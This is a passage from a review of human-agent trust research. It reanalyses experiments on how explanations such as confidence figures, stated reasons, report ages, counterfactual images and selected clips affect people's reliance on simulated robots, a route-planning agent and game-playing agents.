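The explanations therefore made people more selective. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 83.3% of the time. People with either explanation did better than that, and people without one were right 71.9% of the time.

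Most of the improvement came from people following good advice that they would otherwise have rejected. Without an explanation, people made about 28 wrong decisions in a hundred, and about 19 of these were rejections of right advice. With the confidence figure, they made about 20 fewer wrong decisions. In about 15 of those cases they now followed right advice, and in about five they now rejected wrong advice. The earlier undertrust was understandable, however. A person who knows that the robot misses gunmen, but not when, has good reason to wear gear in buildings that it calls safe, because needless gear adds a minute and a missed gunman makes the whole search fail. Counting correct decisions treats these two mistakes as equal. Mission success is a better measure of the harm, and it rose from about half of missions to nearly all.

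*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), a companion paper on the same experiment, gives reasons for some caution. The researchers first tested the robot without explanations and with an early kind of explanation, then added the confidence figures and the three-sensor readings in a second round. The main comparison may therefore be partly between people recruited at different times. Eighteen people, all in groups with explanations, left the study early or skipped questions, so those who remained may have been more patient than average.

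Neither problem seems large enough to account for the result. The researchers assigned 25 people to the faulty robot with confidence figures and analysed data from 19 of them. If the six missing people had made correct decisions only 71.9% of the time, the same rate as people without explanations, the group's average would still have been about 87%.

### A useful robot or an able one

The explanations made people's stated trust less well calibrated, by the test in "Trust, reliance and how studies measure them". Without an explanation, people rated the perfect robot about two points higher than the faulty one (6.39 against 4.31). The gap shrank to half a point with sensor readings and to 0.03 with confidence figures. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison because "it makes little sense to compare across robots of different abilities", but the comparison shows that with confidence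 figures, people's ratings no longer reflected the robot's quality.

The researchers acknowledge that it may seem problematic for people to trust a faulty robot more because it offers explanations. They were also concerned that people who saw the confidence figure felt they understood the robot's decision-making about as well as people who saw the sensor readings, even though the figure doesn't show how the robot reaches its verdicts. Someone who sees only the figure can decide when to wear gear but can't tell that the camera needs repair.

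They reply to the worry about trust that a robot is more useful if it explains itself. They contrast their experiment with earlier work by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people read an explanation of why a system might make mistakes before using it. That explanation worked more or less as an excuse, because it raised trust without helping anyone recognise a mistake. The faulty robot's explanations helped people decide when to follow it.

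The first round of the experiment supports this reply because it included an explanation that did not help people. Some people received readings from the chemical detector and the camera but not the microphone, along with remarks about the danger and the inconvenience of the gear. When the camera missed a gunman, no other reading they received contradicted it. With the faulty robot, these people trusted the robot no more than people who received no explanation (4.28 against 4.31) and made barely more correct decisions (74.0% against 71.9%). If people had trusted the explaining robot merely because it talked more, this explanation should have raised their trust too.

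The reply also fits Lee and See's definition of trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal. People who got a confidence figure from the faulty robot made correct decisions 91.9% of the time, about as often as people with the perfect robot, and they rated the faulty robot according to how much it helped them.

But the scale was meant to measure trust in the robot's ability. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) later printed a version whose statements include that the robot can make sound decisions and that its camera can make accurate readings. Neither is fully true of a robot that can't see gunmen. A person who gives such a robot 6.15 out of 7 may be mistaking the team's success for the robot's ability. This does no harm while she can see the explanation and decide for herself. If she had to choose whether to send the robot alone,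 or if an update removed the confidence figure, the same trust could lead her to rely on the robot too much. The experiment included no such choice.

In a further analysis, *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues compared the trust ratings of 105 people who worked with the faulty robot with how those people had just responded to its recommendations. The people who trusted the robot most had ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next right one. People who followed both, ignored both, or followed the wrong one and ignored the right one trusted it less, with no significant difference between these three patterns.

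By the third mission, trust also correlated more strongly with making correct decisions (.538) than with following the robot (.275). The researchers conclude that trust may be less about confidence that the robot is right than about knowing when it is. If so, a high trust rating for a faulty but predictable robot would be reasonable. But the 105 participants had received different explanations, so part of the correlation may exist because good explanations raised both trust and correct decisions.

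The later analysis by Gurney and colleagues suggests that people may have trusted the explaining robot more partly because they survived more often with it. The analysis used data from the reconnaissance experiment and from a later one with a learning robot. In both, the researchers had scripted the robot's readings, so differences in performance between people with the same robot came from their own choices. Yet people who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, meaning more concerned for their welfare. Each extra correct decision went with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher out of 7 in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second, after allowing for the type of robot and how often people followed it. The researchers suspect that people let their feelings about the outcome affect how they saw the robot.

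The evidence for this is weaker in ratings of ability, which matter most here. The effect was small and uncertain in the first experiment, where only 78 people had answered every statement, and the second gave only weak support. The study is also correlational, so a better understanding of the robot may lead people both to make better decisions and to rate it more highly.

### Cadets who rated the robot low and followed it anyway

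Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested confidence figures again in *Is It My Looks?* (2018). Sixty-one cadets at a US military academy each worked through eight missions of 15 buildings, with a new version of the robot in every mission. Each version was wrong about three of the 15 buildings. The researchers varied whether the robot gave a confidence figure, whether it looked like a wheeled machine or a dog, and whether it admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it.

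| | No explanation | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty part (0–1) | .414 | .275 |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |

Cadets who received no explanation gave the robot a low trust rating but followed nearly nine in ten of its recommendations. With the confidence figure, cadets gave it a higher trust rating, followed it less and made better decisions. In the 2016 experiment, the same kind of explanation had raised compliance from 74.2% to 84.6%, though not significantly. A confidence figure can help people learn when to follow a recommendation, whether they had been following too many or too few.

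The researchers interpret the drop in compliance as calibration because 78.9% is close to the robot's 80% accuracy. The rise in correct decisions is better evidence, since matching percentages alone prove little. A calculation like the one for the 2016 data, with an error rate of 20%, suggests that the confidence figure reduced the share of wrong advice that cadets followed from nearly all to about 35%. The share of right advice they followed rose slightly, from about 86% to 90%. These rates are rough, because the estimate for wrong advice without explanations comes out just above 100%, which is impossible.

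The difference in trust was just as large after the first mission, when each cadet had seen only one robot. Trust was then 2.91 without the confidence figure and 5.00 with it. This suggests that the robot without explanations didn't seem worse merely because each cadet also used robots that gave them.

The worry from 2016 was justified. After each mission, the researchers asked cadets which of the robot's parts needed repair. Cadets felt they understood the robot better when it gave a confidence figure, but they identified the faulty part less often, scoring .275 out of 1, compared with .414 without the figure. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets without the figure had to work out from experience what was wrong with the robot, while those who had it relied on it and stopped thinking about where the recommendations came from. Relying on the figure may work well for someone whose job is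 to enter buildings, but someone who has to maintain the robot, or decide whether to use it in a town where the microphone will be useless, is worse off, and the higher trust rating would hide this.

The robot's appearance and promises mattered much less. Cadets trusted the dog-like robot less than the machine-like one after the first mission (3.58 against 4.39), but the difference disappeared from the second mission on. Admitting mistakes and promising to learn from them had no significant effect on trust, compliance or correct decisions. When the robot gave no confidence figure, doing so raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, but the increase was only marginally significant. Cadets worked with each robot for only one mission, so they never saw one keep its promise.

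### A robot that learned from its mistakes

In a later experiment, the group replaced the POMDP with reinforcement learning, so the robot adjusted its policy after finding out whether a building had been dangerous. To explain that policy, the software represented it as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the sensor readings that ends in a recommendation. The path through the tree gave the reason for a recommendation, such as traces of dangerous chemicals, and changes to the tree showed what the robot had learned. After a mistake, for instance, the robot could tell its teammate that it had updated its model but would still give the same recommendation if it got the same readings.

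About 150 people searched 45 buildings with a robot that gave no explanation, explained its decisions, or explained both its decisions and its learning. According to Gurney and colleagues, people who received both explanations followed the robot significantly more often and made significantly more correct decisions than either other group. The rise in compliance seems to have come from people following the robot's advice to go without gear.

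This is weaker evidence of calibration than the earlier experiments provide, because all the robots were equally accurate. According to Gurney and colleagues, the robot made the same five mistakes with everyone, so a person who always followed it would have been right about 40 of the 45 buildings. Participants averaged roughly 29. The gain could therefore have come from following the robot more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Two of the five mistakes were also potentially deadly, because the robot wrongly advised going without gear.

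The same analysis found that a questionnaire was a poor predictor of behaviour. Before each of these experiments, participants filled in a 12-item scale on how readily they trust other people. Their scores did not predict how often they followed the robot in the 2016 experiment or in the one with cadets. In the experiment with the learning robot, people who scored one point higher followed the robot about five percentage points less often, the opposite of what the scale's designers intended. People's early choices predicted their behaviour better. Those who followed the learning robot's advice immediately after its first mistake followed it about 19 percentage points more often over the remaining 38 buildings than those who did not.

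The robots in all these experiments were simulated, and participants had little to lose but time. The more important limit on the 2016 result is that only one of the faulty robot's sensors failed. The microphone usually revealed the failure, which lowered the robot's confidence figure. If every sensor had missed the same threat, the robot would have reported high confidence in a wrong answer, and people who had learned to rely on that figure would have walked in without gear. Confidence scores have a mixed record outside robotics as well, as "Mazes and the cost of checking an explanation" describes.

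## A route-planning agent that was wrong a third of the time

The faulty reconnaissance robot's mistakes were often detectable because its microphone and camera readings conflicted. An agent can also be wrong because conditions have changed and only its supervisor knows. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether a short reason is enough for the supervisor to notice such a mistake, and whether a longer one helps further.

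### The convoy and its messages

Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles (the one they rode in, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone) through a simulated town. Icons on a map marked possible hazards ahead, such as a roadside bomb, a sniper or dense fog. Whenever the convoy approached one, a route-planning program named RoboLeader proposed a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. A commander sent text messages confirming some hazards and reporting that others had cleared. If a hazard had cleared, the proposal was wrong and the convoy should have stayed on its route.

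Each participant completed three scenarios of about 30 minutes. RoboLeader made six proposals in each, four right and two wrong, so each participant had 12 right proposals to accept and 6 wrong ones to reject. The map and the commander's messages contained everything participants needed to decide without RoboLeader, but they also had to watch camera feeds for hostile people, ignore messages meant for other units and answer 18 questions per scenario, such as how many dump trucks they had passed.

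The researchers analysed data from 60 people with an average age of 21, in three groups of 20. They had recruited 76, but equipment faults ended nine sessions and three people fell asleep. The groups differed only in the message that came with each proposal.

| Group | What the message contained |
|---|---|
| No reason | A notice that RoboLeader recommended changing the route |
| Reason | The notice and the hazard behind it, such as a possible roadside bomb |
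| Reason and time | The notice, the hazard and the number of hours since RoboLeader received the report |

Wright and colleagues added the time to make participants think about the quality of the information instead of simply responding. It did not express how confident RoboLeader was. They explained what the number meant but not how to use it, so participants had to guess. A six-hour-old report of fog is probably out of date, but a roadside bomb reported six hours ago may well still be there. To spot a wrong proposal, participants needed the commander's latest information on the hazard, which they could not get from the age of RoboLeader's report.

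### A reason helped, and the time undid much of the benefit

The researchers predicted that people would do best with a reason alone.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.15 | 2.65 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Right decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Seconds per decision | 7.64 | 7.51 | 8.14 |
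| Seconds to accept a wrong proposal | 8.04 | 6.09 | 7.90 |
| Trust (12–84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| Usability (8–56) | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |

People who saw no reason accepted 54% of the wrong proposals. Giving a reason cut this to 19% (p = .001), but adding the time raised it to 44% (p = .016 for the difference from a reason alone). In every group, people accepted between 91% and 94% of the right proposals. Nearly all of the improvement from giving a reason therefore came from people rejecting bad advice, whereas with the reconnaissance robot most of it had come from people following good advice that they would otherwise have rejected.

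People also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Only 2 of the 20 who saw no reason rejected every wrong proposal, compared with 9 who saw a reason and 6 who saw a reason and a time. Eight people accepted all six wrong proposals, and six of those eight had seen no reason.

The reason only repeated what the icon on the map already showed. It probably helped because it named the hazard that people had to check against the commander's messages when they were making the decision. Without it, they had to look for the hazard themselves, and many seem to have accepted RoboLeader's recommendation without checking.

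The evidence about decisions overall is weaker. Accepting everything would have given 12 correct decisions out of 18, and all three groups averaged more than that. A reason raised the average from 14.10 to 15.70, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .053), and the fall to 14.70 with the time was not significant. Decision times did not differ significantly either, so people's better judgement did not come with significantly slower answers.

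The experiment had 20 people per group and dozens of tests, so a second experiment is needed to confirm the harm from adding the time. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported the same pattern in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (automation bias is a tendency to go along with a machine), but that paper describes the same experiment.

### The best decisions came with the lowest trust

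Wright and colleagues expected a reason to raise trust and adding the time to lower it, but the ratings showed the opposite. People who saw only a reason made the best decisions but reported the least trust, and they found RoboLeader significantly less usable than people who saw no reason did. An experimenter who looked only at the ratings would have preferred the message with the time, even though people who saw it accepted more than twice as many wrong proposals.

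The low ratings make sense if people who catch an agent's mistakes rate it lower as a result. The questionnaire included items on whether the display could be deceptive and whether it sometimes behaved unpredictably, and someone who had just rejected five wrong proposals had reason to agree.

The researchers concluded that adding the time made trust calibration worse. People who saw the time trusted RoboLeader more than those who saw only a reason (p = .029), though it was no more reliable, and they accepted more of its mistakes. But the difference in trust was about 7 points on a scale with a range of 72, or roughly 0.6 on each seven-point question, and there was no significant effect on trust across all three groups. The agent was equally reliable for everyone, and nobody estimated how often it was right, so we can't tell from the trust scores which group's trust best matched its reliability.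 The better evidence of poor calibration is that people who saw the time accepted right and wrong proposals at more similar rates.

### More information about the detour

In the first experiment, participants knew nothing about the detour except that it was at least as safe as the original route. For the second experiment, Wright and colleagues recruited another 73 people, 60 of whom completed it, and marked one hazard on the original route and two on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons now listed each hazard with a weight of high, medium or low, and the version with times also gave the age of every report.

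The acceptance rates in this table come from the average counts in the report.

| | Accepted right proposals | Accepted wrong proposals | Right decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| No reason | 93% | 54% | 14.10 |
| Reason | 91% | 19% | 15.70 |
| Reason and time | 94% | 44% | 14.70 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| No reason | 69% | 17% | 13.20 |
| Reason | 68% | 15% | 13.30 |
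| Reason and time | 74% | 25% | 13.40 |

In the second experiment, neither the reason nor the time made a significant difference to any of these figures. Trust was 51 to 52 points in every group.

One cause is that people who saw no reason already accepted only 17% of the wrong proposals, which left little room for a reason to help. But these people were rejecting more of everything, so the result doesn't show that people who know enough about their surroundings don't need an explanation. They accepted about half of all proposals, compared with 80% in the first experiment, and turned down almost a third of the right ones. The extra icons did help them tell right proposals from wrong ones somewhat, since the gap between the acceptance rates for the two widened from 39 points to 52, but much of the fall in accepted mistakes came from a greater reluctance to accept any proposal.

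The researchers think their design caused this reluctance. At each decision, people chose whether to reject the detour, and they had two facts about the detour but only one about the original route. The researchers cite Shafir (1993), which suggests that extra information about an option gives people more reasons to reject it. RoboLeader was right two thirds of the time, so rejecting its proposals indiscriminately did more harm than good. All three groups had lower total scores than in the first experiment, though the difference was significant only for people who saw a reason without a time (p = .003).

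Most mistakes in the second experiment were rejections of correct proposals. To avoid these mistakes, people had to compare the hazards on two routes. People who saw RoboLeader's weights, which might have helped with that comparison, rejected as many correct proposals as people who did not.

The second experiment is therefore poor evidence that reasons are useless to well-informed people. It used different participants and messages from the first, and its groups were too small to detect anything but fairly big effects. Participants whose messages included the time again accepted the most mistakes, 25% against 15% for those given only a reason, but this difference could easily be chance.

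In this experiment, when the screen showed a reason, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation rejected fewer wrong proposals than low scorers did. Without a reason, the two groups did about equally well. A reason gives people something to check, which may help only those inclined to check it. However, the first experiment showed no such pattern, and a test of whether the effect of a reason depended on the score was not significant.

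### Complacency or overload

A person can accept a wrong proposal because she doesn't check it, or because she tries to check it and is overwhelmed. Designers need to know which happened, because giving people more to check may help if they are complacent but will make matters worse if they are overloaded.

Wright and colleagues hoped that decision times would distinguish the two, assuming that complacent people answer quickly, but the times were largely inconclusive. In the first experiment, people who saw only a reason were the quickest to accept wrong proposals, at 6.09 seconds, which would make them the most complacent group. Yet they accepted the fewest wrong proposals, and the 6.09-second figure comes from only 11 people.

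The report gives two figures for how long people who saw the times took to accept a wrong proposal in the second experiment. One is 12.39 seconds, about as long as they took to reject one, and the researchers read this as a hint of complacency. The other is 15.70 seconds, nearly three seconds longer than for a rejection, which would suggest that people were struggling. The longer figure has a much wider spread, so a few very slow answers probably account for the difference.

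Participants' own ratings in the first experiment suggest complacency rather than overload. People who saw the time reported less time pressure than people who saw only a reason (45.75 points against 61.75) and less frustration (34.00 against 48.50). They also did better on the questions about their surroundings. Overloaded people should have felt more hurried and noticed less. The researchers suspect that people who saw the time neglected the route decisions and watched the town instead. This evidence is thin too, because none of the differences in workload met the strict threshold the researchers set for testing six ratings at once.

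Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior*, analysed participants' decisions and where they looked on the screen. They concluded that people who saw no reason were probably complacent, while those who saw the reason and the time were more likely "overwhelmed by the amount and/or type of information" and had trouble using it to decide. If so, the two groups accepted wrong proposals at similar rates for different reasons, which can't be seen by counting mistakes.

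This is the most direct evidence on the question, but a person's gaze doesn't show whether she understands what she sees. In the army report, cruder eye measures (pupil size and the number and length of fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point) did not differ significantly between groups, but only 12 people per group had complete recordings.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which studied the same task, attributed increases in effort and complacent behaviour to the ambiguous information. The effort ratings in the army report hardly support this. They were 71.25 with a reason, 72.25 with a reason and a time, and 76.25 with neither.

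The phrase "amount and/or type" also leaves open which of the two matters, which is the main question for designers. Amount probably wasn't the cause in the first experiment. The message grew by only one number, the time, and the simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged a proposal, so nobody had to decide in a hurry. The type of information is a more likely cause. The number seemed important, but people had no rule for using it, and someone who can't interpret a clue may fall back on the agent's suggestion. This is close to the researchers' explanation that the time created ambiguity, which encouraged people to defer. It also fits the scores of the best participants. Six of the twelve people who made all 18 decisions correctly had seen the time, so the number did not confuse everyone.

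The messages in the second experiment were long enough to cause overload, and there are some signs of it. People who saw the times spotted fewer hostile targets than people who saw only reasons (40.30 against 47.65, p = .052). Across all three groups, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong proposals. But people who saw the times did not report a heavier workload, and they made as many right decisions as everyone else.

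An extra group, given the time along with a rule for using it, could have helped to separate the possible causes. If that group had rejected the wrong proposals, confusion would have been the likely cause. If it had kept accepting them, overload or complacency would have been more plausible.

### How much an agent should show

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how well a display lets people understand an agent's intentions, reasoning and plans. A widely used 2014 model by Chen and colleagues sorts this information into three levels. The lowest covers what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, the middle covers its reasons, and the highest covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. RoboLeader's reasons and times all belong to the middle level, so the convoy experiments cannot show whether confidence figures or predictions would overwhelm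 people.

Bhaskara (2017) reviewed this research for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. Studies generally found that people performed better when they could see an agent's reasoning, with no clear effect on response times or workload. Some studies found that adding even more information made performance worse. The review cites two papers for this, both with Wright as lead author, so the evidence came largely from one research group.

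Results on trust were inconsistent. In a study by Mercado and colleagues, people trusted the agent more only when it showed its uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing the agent's reasoning raised trust but adding uncertainty did not. They also found that showing reasoning and predicted outcomes together improved people's awareness of the situation, but the improvement disappeared when the display included uncertainty. Usability ratings rose with uncertainty information in Mercado's study but fell with it in one by Stowers and colleagues. Bhaskara concluded that research had not yet established how much information to show or what kind.

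"More transparency" means something different in each experiment. The fullest display adds the agent's uncertainty in one study and the age of a report in another. We can infer little about one from a result about the other, so a general rule that a medium amount is best would go well beyond the evidence.

It may be more useful to ask what people can do with each item. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends that operators be able to understand a system's reasons, its limitations, how it might err and how confident it is, all of which can help them decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. The age of a report can help too, but only if the person knows how quickly that kind of report goes out of date. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, distinguishes disclosing information from clarifying it.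 In those terms, RoboLeader disclosed the time of each report but left people to work out what that time meant.

In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), people with a more transparent aid used its advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work less demanding. They also trusted the aid more, whereas in the first RoboLeader experiment people trusted the agent least when they judged its proposals most accurately. In the 2025 study, feedback designed to calibrate people's trust did not make them use the advice more accurately, and it did not add to the benefit of transparency.

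## Choosing among Pac-Man agents

In the convoy experiments, people judged the proposals of a single agent. People with several agents must decide which one to use for each job. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people which agent should play on their behalf. They used the answer to measure appropriate trust, reasoning that people would choose the agent they considered more reliable.

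The choice among Pac-Man agents has a right answer, unlike the "trust calibration" task in *ReShap* (2026). In that task, people watch paired clips of an Atari agent's original policy and a simplified policy that people can read, then rate their trust in each from 1 to 5.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, found a case in which people understood better what each agent was doing but were no better at choosing among them.

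### Three agents with different rewards

The researchers trained three agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating pills for 10 points each and avoiding ghosts. A few power pills, worth 50 points each, briefly turn the ghosts blue. Pac-Man can then eat the ghosts for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in succession. The agents differed mainly in the reward they received during training. The researchers measured how each one did over 50 games.

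| Agent | Reward in training | Average score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost agent | The game's own points | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power-pill agent | Only for eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghosts agent | A small reward for every step without dying | 944 | 6,490 |

None of the three agents is best at everything. The fear-ghosts agent survived about nine times as long as the others but scored less than half as many points as the blue-ghost agent. To choose well, a person has to trust each agent for one purpose and not for another, which Lee and See call specificity.

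All participants saw five still screens from each agent's games, each with the action the agent took. Software had picked the moments when the choice of action mattered most. One group saw nothing more. Two other groups also saw a counterfactual image for each screen, a version that software had altered so that the agent would act differently. A slider faded the real screen into the altered one. In one of the paper's examples, Pac-Man does not take the shortest way to a pill, and a viewer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the route. On the altered screen the ghost is gone and the agent heads straight for the pill, which shows that it was avoiding the ghost.

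To make these images, the researchers sorted screens by the action that the agent takes on them. They then trained a generator network G, which receives a screen s and a different action a′ and paints a new screen G(s, a′). Training pushes down the sum

L = L_adv + L_cls + 10 · L_rec.

L_adv is high when a second network can distinguish the painted screens from real ones. L_cls is high when that network does not classify the painted screen as one on which the agent would take action a′. To compute L_rec, the generator translates the painted screen back to the original action a, and the result is compared with the real screen, ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖. This term discourages changes unrelated to the action.

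This training doesn't involve the agent itself, because the second network only estimates what the agent would do. The researchers therefore fed painted screens to the agents afterwards to see whether they acted as intended. The blue-ghost agent did so on 59% of the screens, the power-pill agent on 49% and the fear-ghosts agent on 46%. For images from an older method, which the other explanation group saw, the rates were 28%, 20% and 20%. If the images in the user study were typical, around half of those from the newer method were misleading, because the agent would not have taken the action written above them.

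### Better understanding, no better choices

The researchers recruited 30 people per group through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After exclusions, 30 remained in the group without counterfactual images, 28 in the group with the older kind and 23 in the group with the new kind. Before seeing the agents, everyone read the rules of Ms. Pac-Man, played it and had to pass a quiz.

To measure understanding, the researchers asked people to select up to two objects that were most important for each agent's strategy. The list had ordinary pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts, cherries and Pac-Man. A person earned a point for selecting only the object that the agent's training had made it focus on. Selecting Pac-Man as well did not lose them the point. Someone who picked one of the five objects besides Pac-Man at random would average 0.6 points in total across the three agents. People without counterfactual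 images averaged 0.8, people with the older images 1.18 and people with the new images 1.65. Scores were higher with the new images than with no images (p = .001) or the older images (p = .038).

For each pair of agents, people then chose which one should play on their behalf to get more points, and which one to survive longer. The researchers left out the survival question for the pair of blue-ghost and power-pill agents because they lived about equally long, which left five questions. People could see their earlier descriptions of the agents, along with the same screens and images, and earned five cents for each right answer.

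The groups did not differ significantly. The p-values were .852 for the new images against no images, .876 for the new images against the older ones, and .536 for the older images against no images.

The counterfactual images did not make people more satisfied either. After the understanding task, participants without these images rated their satisfaction with what they saw at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those with the older images gave 3.20, significantly lower (p = .004). The researchers had predicted that the new images would raise satisfaction, and report only that they did not. But they tested only for a rise, and the comparison with no images gave p = .996, which is so close to 1 that satisfaction was clearly lower with the new images. Huber and colleagues suggest that interpreting the images took effort, and several participants complained about visual artefacts in them.

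The analysis excluded seven people from the group with the new images and none from the group without images. One ground for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual image, which could apply only to people who had such images. The analysis may therefore have removed careless participants from one group but not the other. This cannot account for the whole gain in understanding, because even if all seven had scored only 0.8, the average with the new images would still have been about 1.45. The uneven exclusions also make the result of the choice task more striking, since a group with fewer careless people should have chosen better for that reason alone.

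### What the missing improvement can show

A high p-value can come from groups too small to reveal an effect, so it does not mean that the effect is probably absent. Huber and colleagues planned for 28 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). If scores on the five questions spread about as widely as pure guesses would, one standard deviation is about 1.1 questions, so the study was designed to detect an improvement of about 0.8 questions. It would have missed an improvement half that size roughly two times in three.

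Because the tests were one-sided, p would have been near .5 if both groups had chosen equally well. A value of .852 means that people with the new images chose slightly worse than people without any, though the drop could easily be chance. By a rough calculation from this value, an improvement of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.3 questions out of five, would be hard to reconcile with the data.

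So the study makes a large benefit unlikely for these images, agents and participants, but a small one is still possible. It is better evidence than most null results in this field, because the same people showed a clear gain on another test with the same images. If they had been inattentive or the images had been useless, neither test would have shown a gain.

### Knowing the strategy without knowing the game

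Huber and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of expertise. To pick the right agent, people have to know what each one is doing and judge which strategy suits the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, they write, people often assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points, but an aggressive agent can score more because blue ghosts are worth so much. Eating all four after one power pill earns 3,000 points, as many as 300 ordinary pills.

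The scoring of the choice task makes this explanation plausible. Suppose a person understands all three strategies perfectly but believes that the longest survivor gets the most points. In each of the two pairs that include the fear-ghosts agent, she picks it for both goals, so she is right about survival and wrong about points. That gives her two right answers, plus possibly a third for the blue-ghost agent against the power-pill agent, while random guessing gives 2.5 on average. Anyone who thinks that one agent in such a pair is better at both goals also gets one of the two answers right, whichever agent she prefers. Better understanding could raise scores only among people who had realised that careful play is a poor way to score points.

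The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, people with the new images should have done well on the two survival questions and badly on the questions about points, but the paper reports only totals. Other explanations would also fit. People still misjudged nearly half of the strategies, averaging 1.65 out of three. Knowing which object an agent focuses on also does not reveal how skilful it is. An agent might chase blue ghosts constantly but catch few of them, which would be hard to tell from five still screens.

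The remedy depends on the cause. If people misjudge the game, they need to learn which strategies work. If they cannot see how skilful the agents are, they need to see more play or the performance figures. The average scores and survival times in the table above would have answered all five questions, which is why the researchers cropped the score display from the screens. An explanation of an agent's strategy is a poor substitute for such records when they exist for the job at hand.

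### Selected clips and highlighted pixels

The 2021 study had given people a simpler version of the choice. It also used three Ms. Pac-Man agents: one trained on the game's points, one rewarded only for power pills, and one trained on the game's points with a heavy penalty for being caught by a ghost. For each pair of agents, people watched short videos of both and picked the one that should play for them. They earned a ten-cent bonus if they picked the agent with the higher score.

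Huber and colleagues varied which moments the videos showed. For one half of the 133 participants, the software drew five moments at random from a long recording of the agent's play, so people mostly saw common situations. For the other half, the software picked the moments in which the agent's choice mattered most. It measured the importance of a state s as

I(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂),

where a₁ is the action with the highest expected future reward Q and a₂ the one with the second highest. In an empty corridor the two values are nearly equal, while next to a ghost they can be far apart. The software skipped moments that looked too similar to ones it had already chosen. Half of the people in each of these groups also saw a saliency map, laid over the video in green.

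| Share of right choices (guessing gives 50%) | Random clips | Selected clips |
|---|---|---|
| Without saliency maps | 54% | 70% |
| With saliency maps | 65% | 71% |

Selecting the clips helped people who had no saliency maps. They picked the better agent 2.1 times out of three with selected clips and 1.63 times with random ones (p = .014). Guessing would average 1.5, so people learned almost nothing about an agent's quality from watching it in ordinary situations. Saliency maps had no significant effect with either random clips (p = .062) or selected ones (p = .307). Among people who had the maps, the advantage of selected clips was also not significant (p = .180), so the evidence that selection helps comes from one comparison.

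This result fits with the failure of the counterfactual images in 2023. The 2021 question had a single goal, so people did not need to see that one agent could be better for scoring points and worse for survival. The 2021 clips also showed the agents in motion, which gives some idea of their skill. In the 2023 study, even the group without counterfactual images saw screens that the same method had selected, so the images had to add something to material that may already have been the most useful part.

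The saliency maps failed partly because people could not interpret them. Most participants based their choices on how the agents played and seldom mentioned the green highlighting. One wrote, "I don't know if I would prefer an AI that 'looked' around more". Widely spread attention was a sign that an agent had not yet learned which information was important. In pilot tests, some people took it as a reason to trust the agent, because the agent seemed to consider more information.

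People with some training in AI may read the maps better. Those who had taken a course or done research in the field chose correctly 2.5 times out of three on average when they saw both selected clips and maps, compared with 1.6 times when they saw only selected clips. The evidence is weak, though, because each group had only four or five such people.

### Clips of two agents disagreeing

Selected clips can also mislead people, because each agent has its own clips and how flattering they are depends on chance. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes an experiment with three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. All three played decently, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Participants who saw separate clips of each agent, chosen for importance, struggled to pick the better one. Several found the best agent "indecisive", probably because one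 of its clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs. In an additional check, separate clips did help people compare agents whose skill differed substantially.

The researchers then made clips of the moments in which two agents disagree. While one agent plays, the software asks at every step what the other would do. Where the answers differ, it lets the other agent play on from that point for a few steps and compares the states that the two have reached:

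importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|.

V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good a state is, after both are put on the same scale. The software keeps the disagreements with the greatest importance and shows both agents on one screen, starting from the same position.

Of the 74 participants, those who saw these clips picked the better agent significantly more often than those who saw separate clips, for all three pairs. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so people who saw separate clips were about as sure of their choices even though they chose worse.

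The clips never show a mistake that both agents make, because it is not a disagreement, and a danger that neither agent recognises adds nothing to the importance score. These gaps matter less when someone only has to choose between two agents, such as an old and a new version of the same policy. "Judging whether an updated agent got better or worse" covers that decision.

### What an agent's priorities leave out

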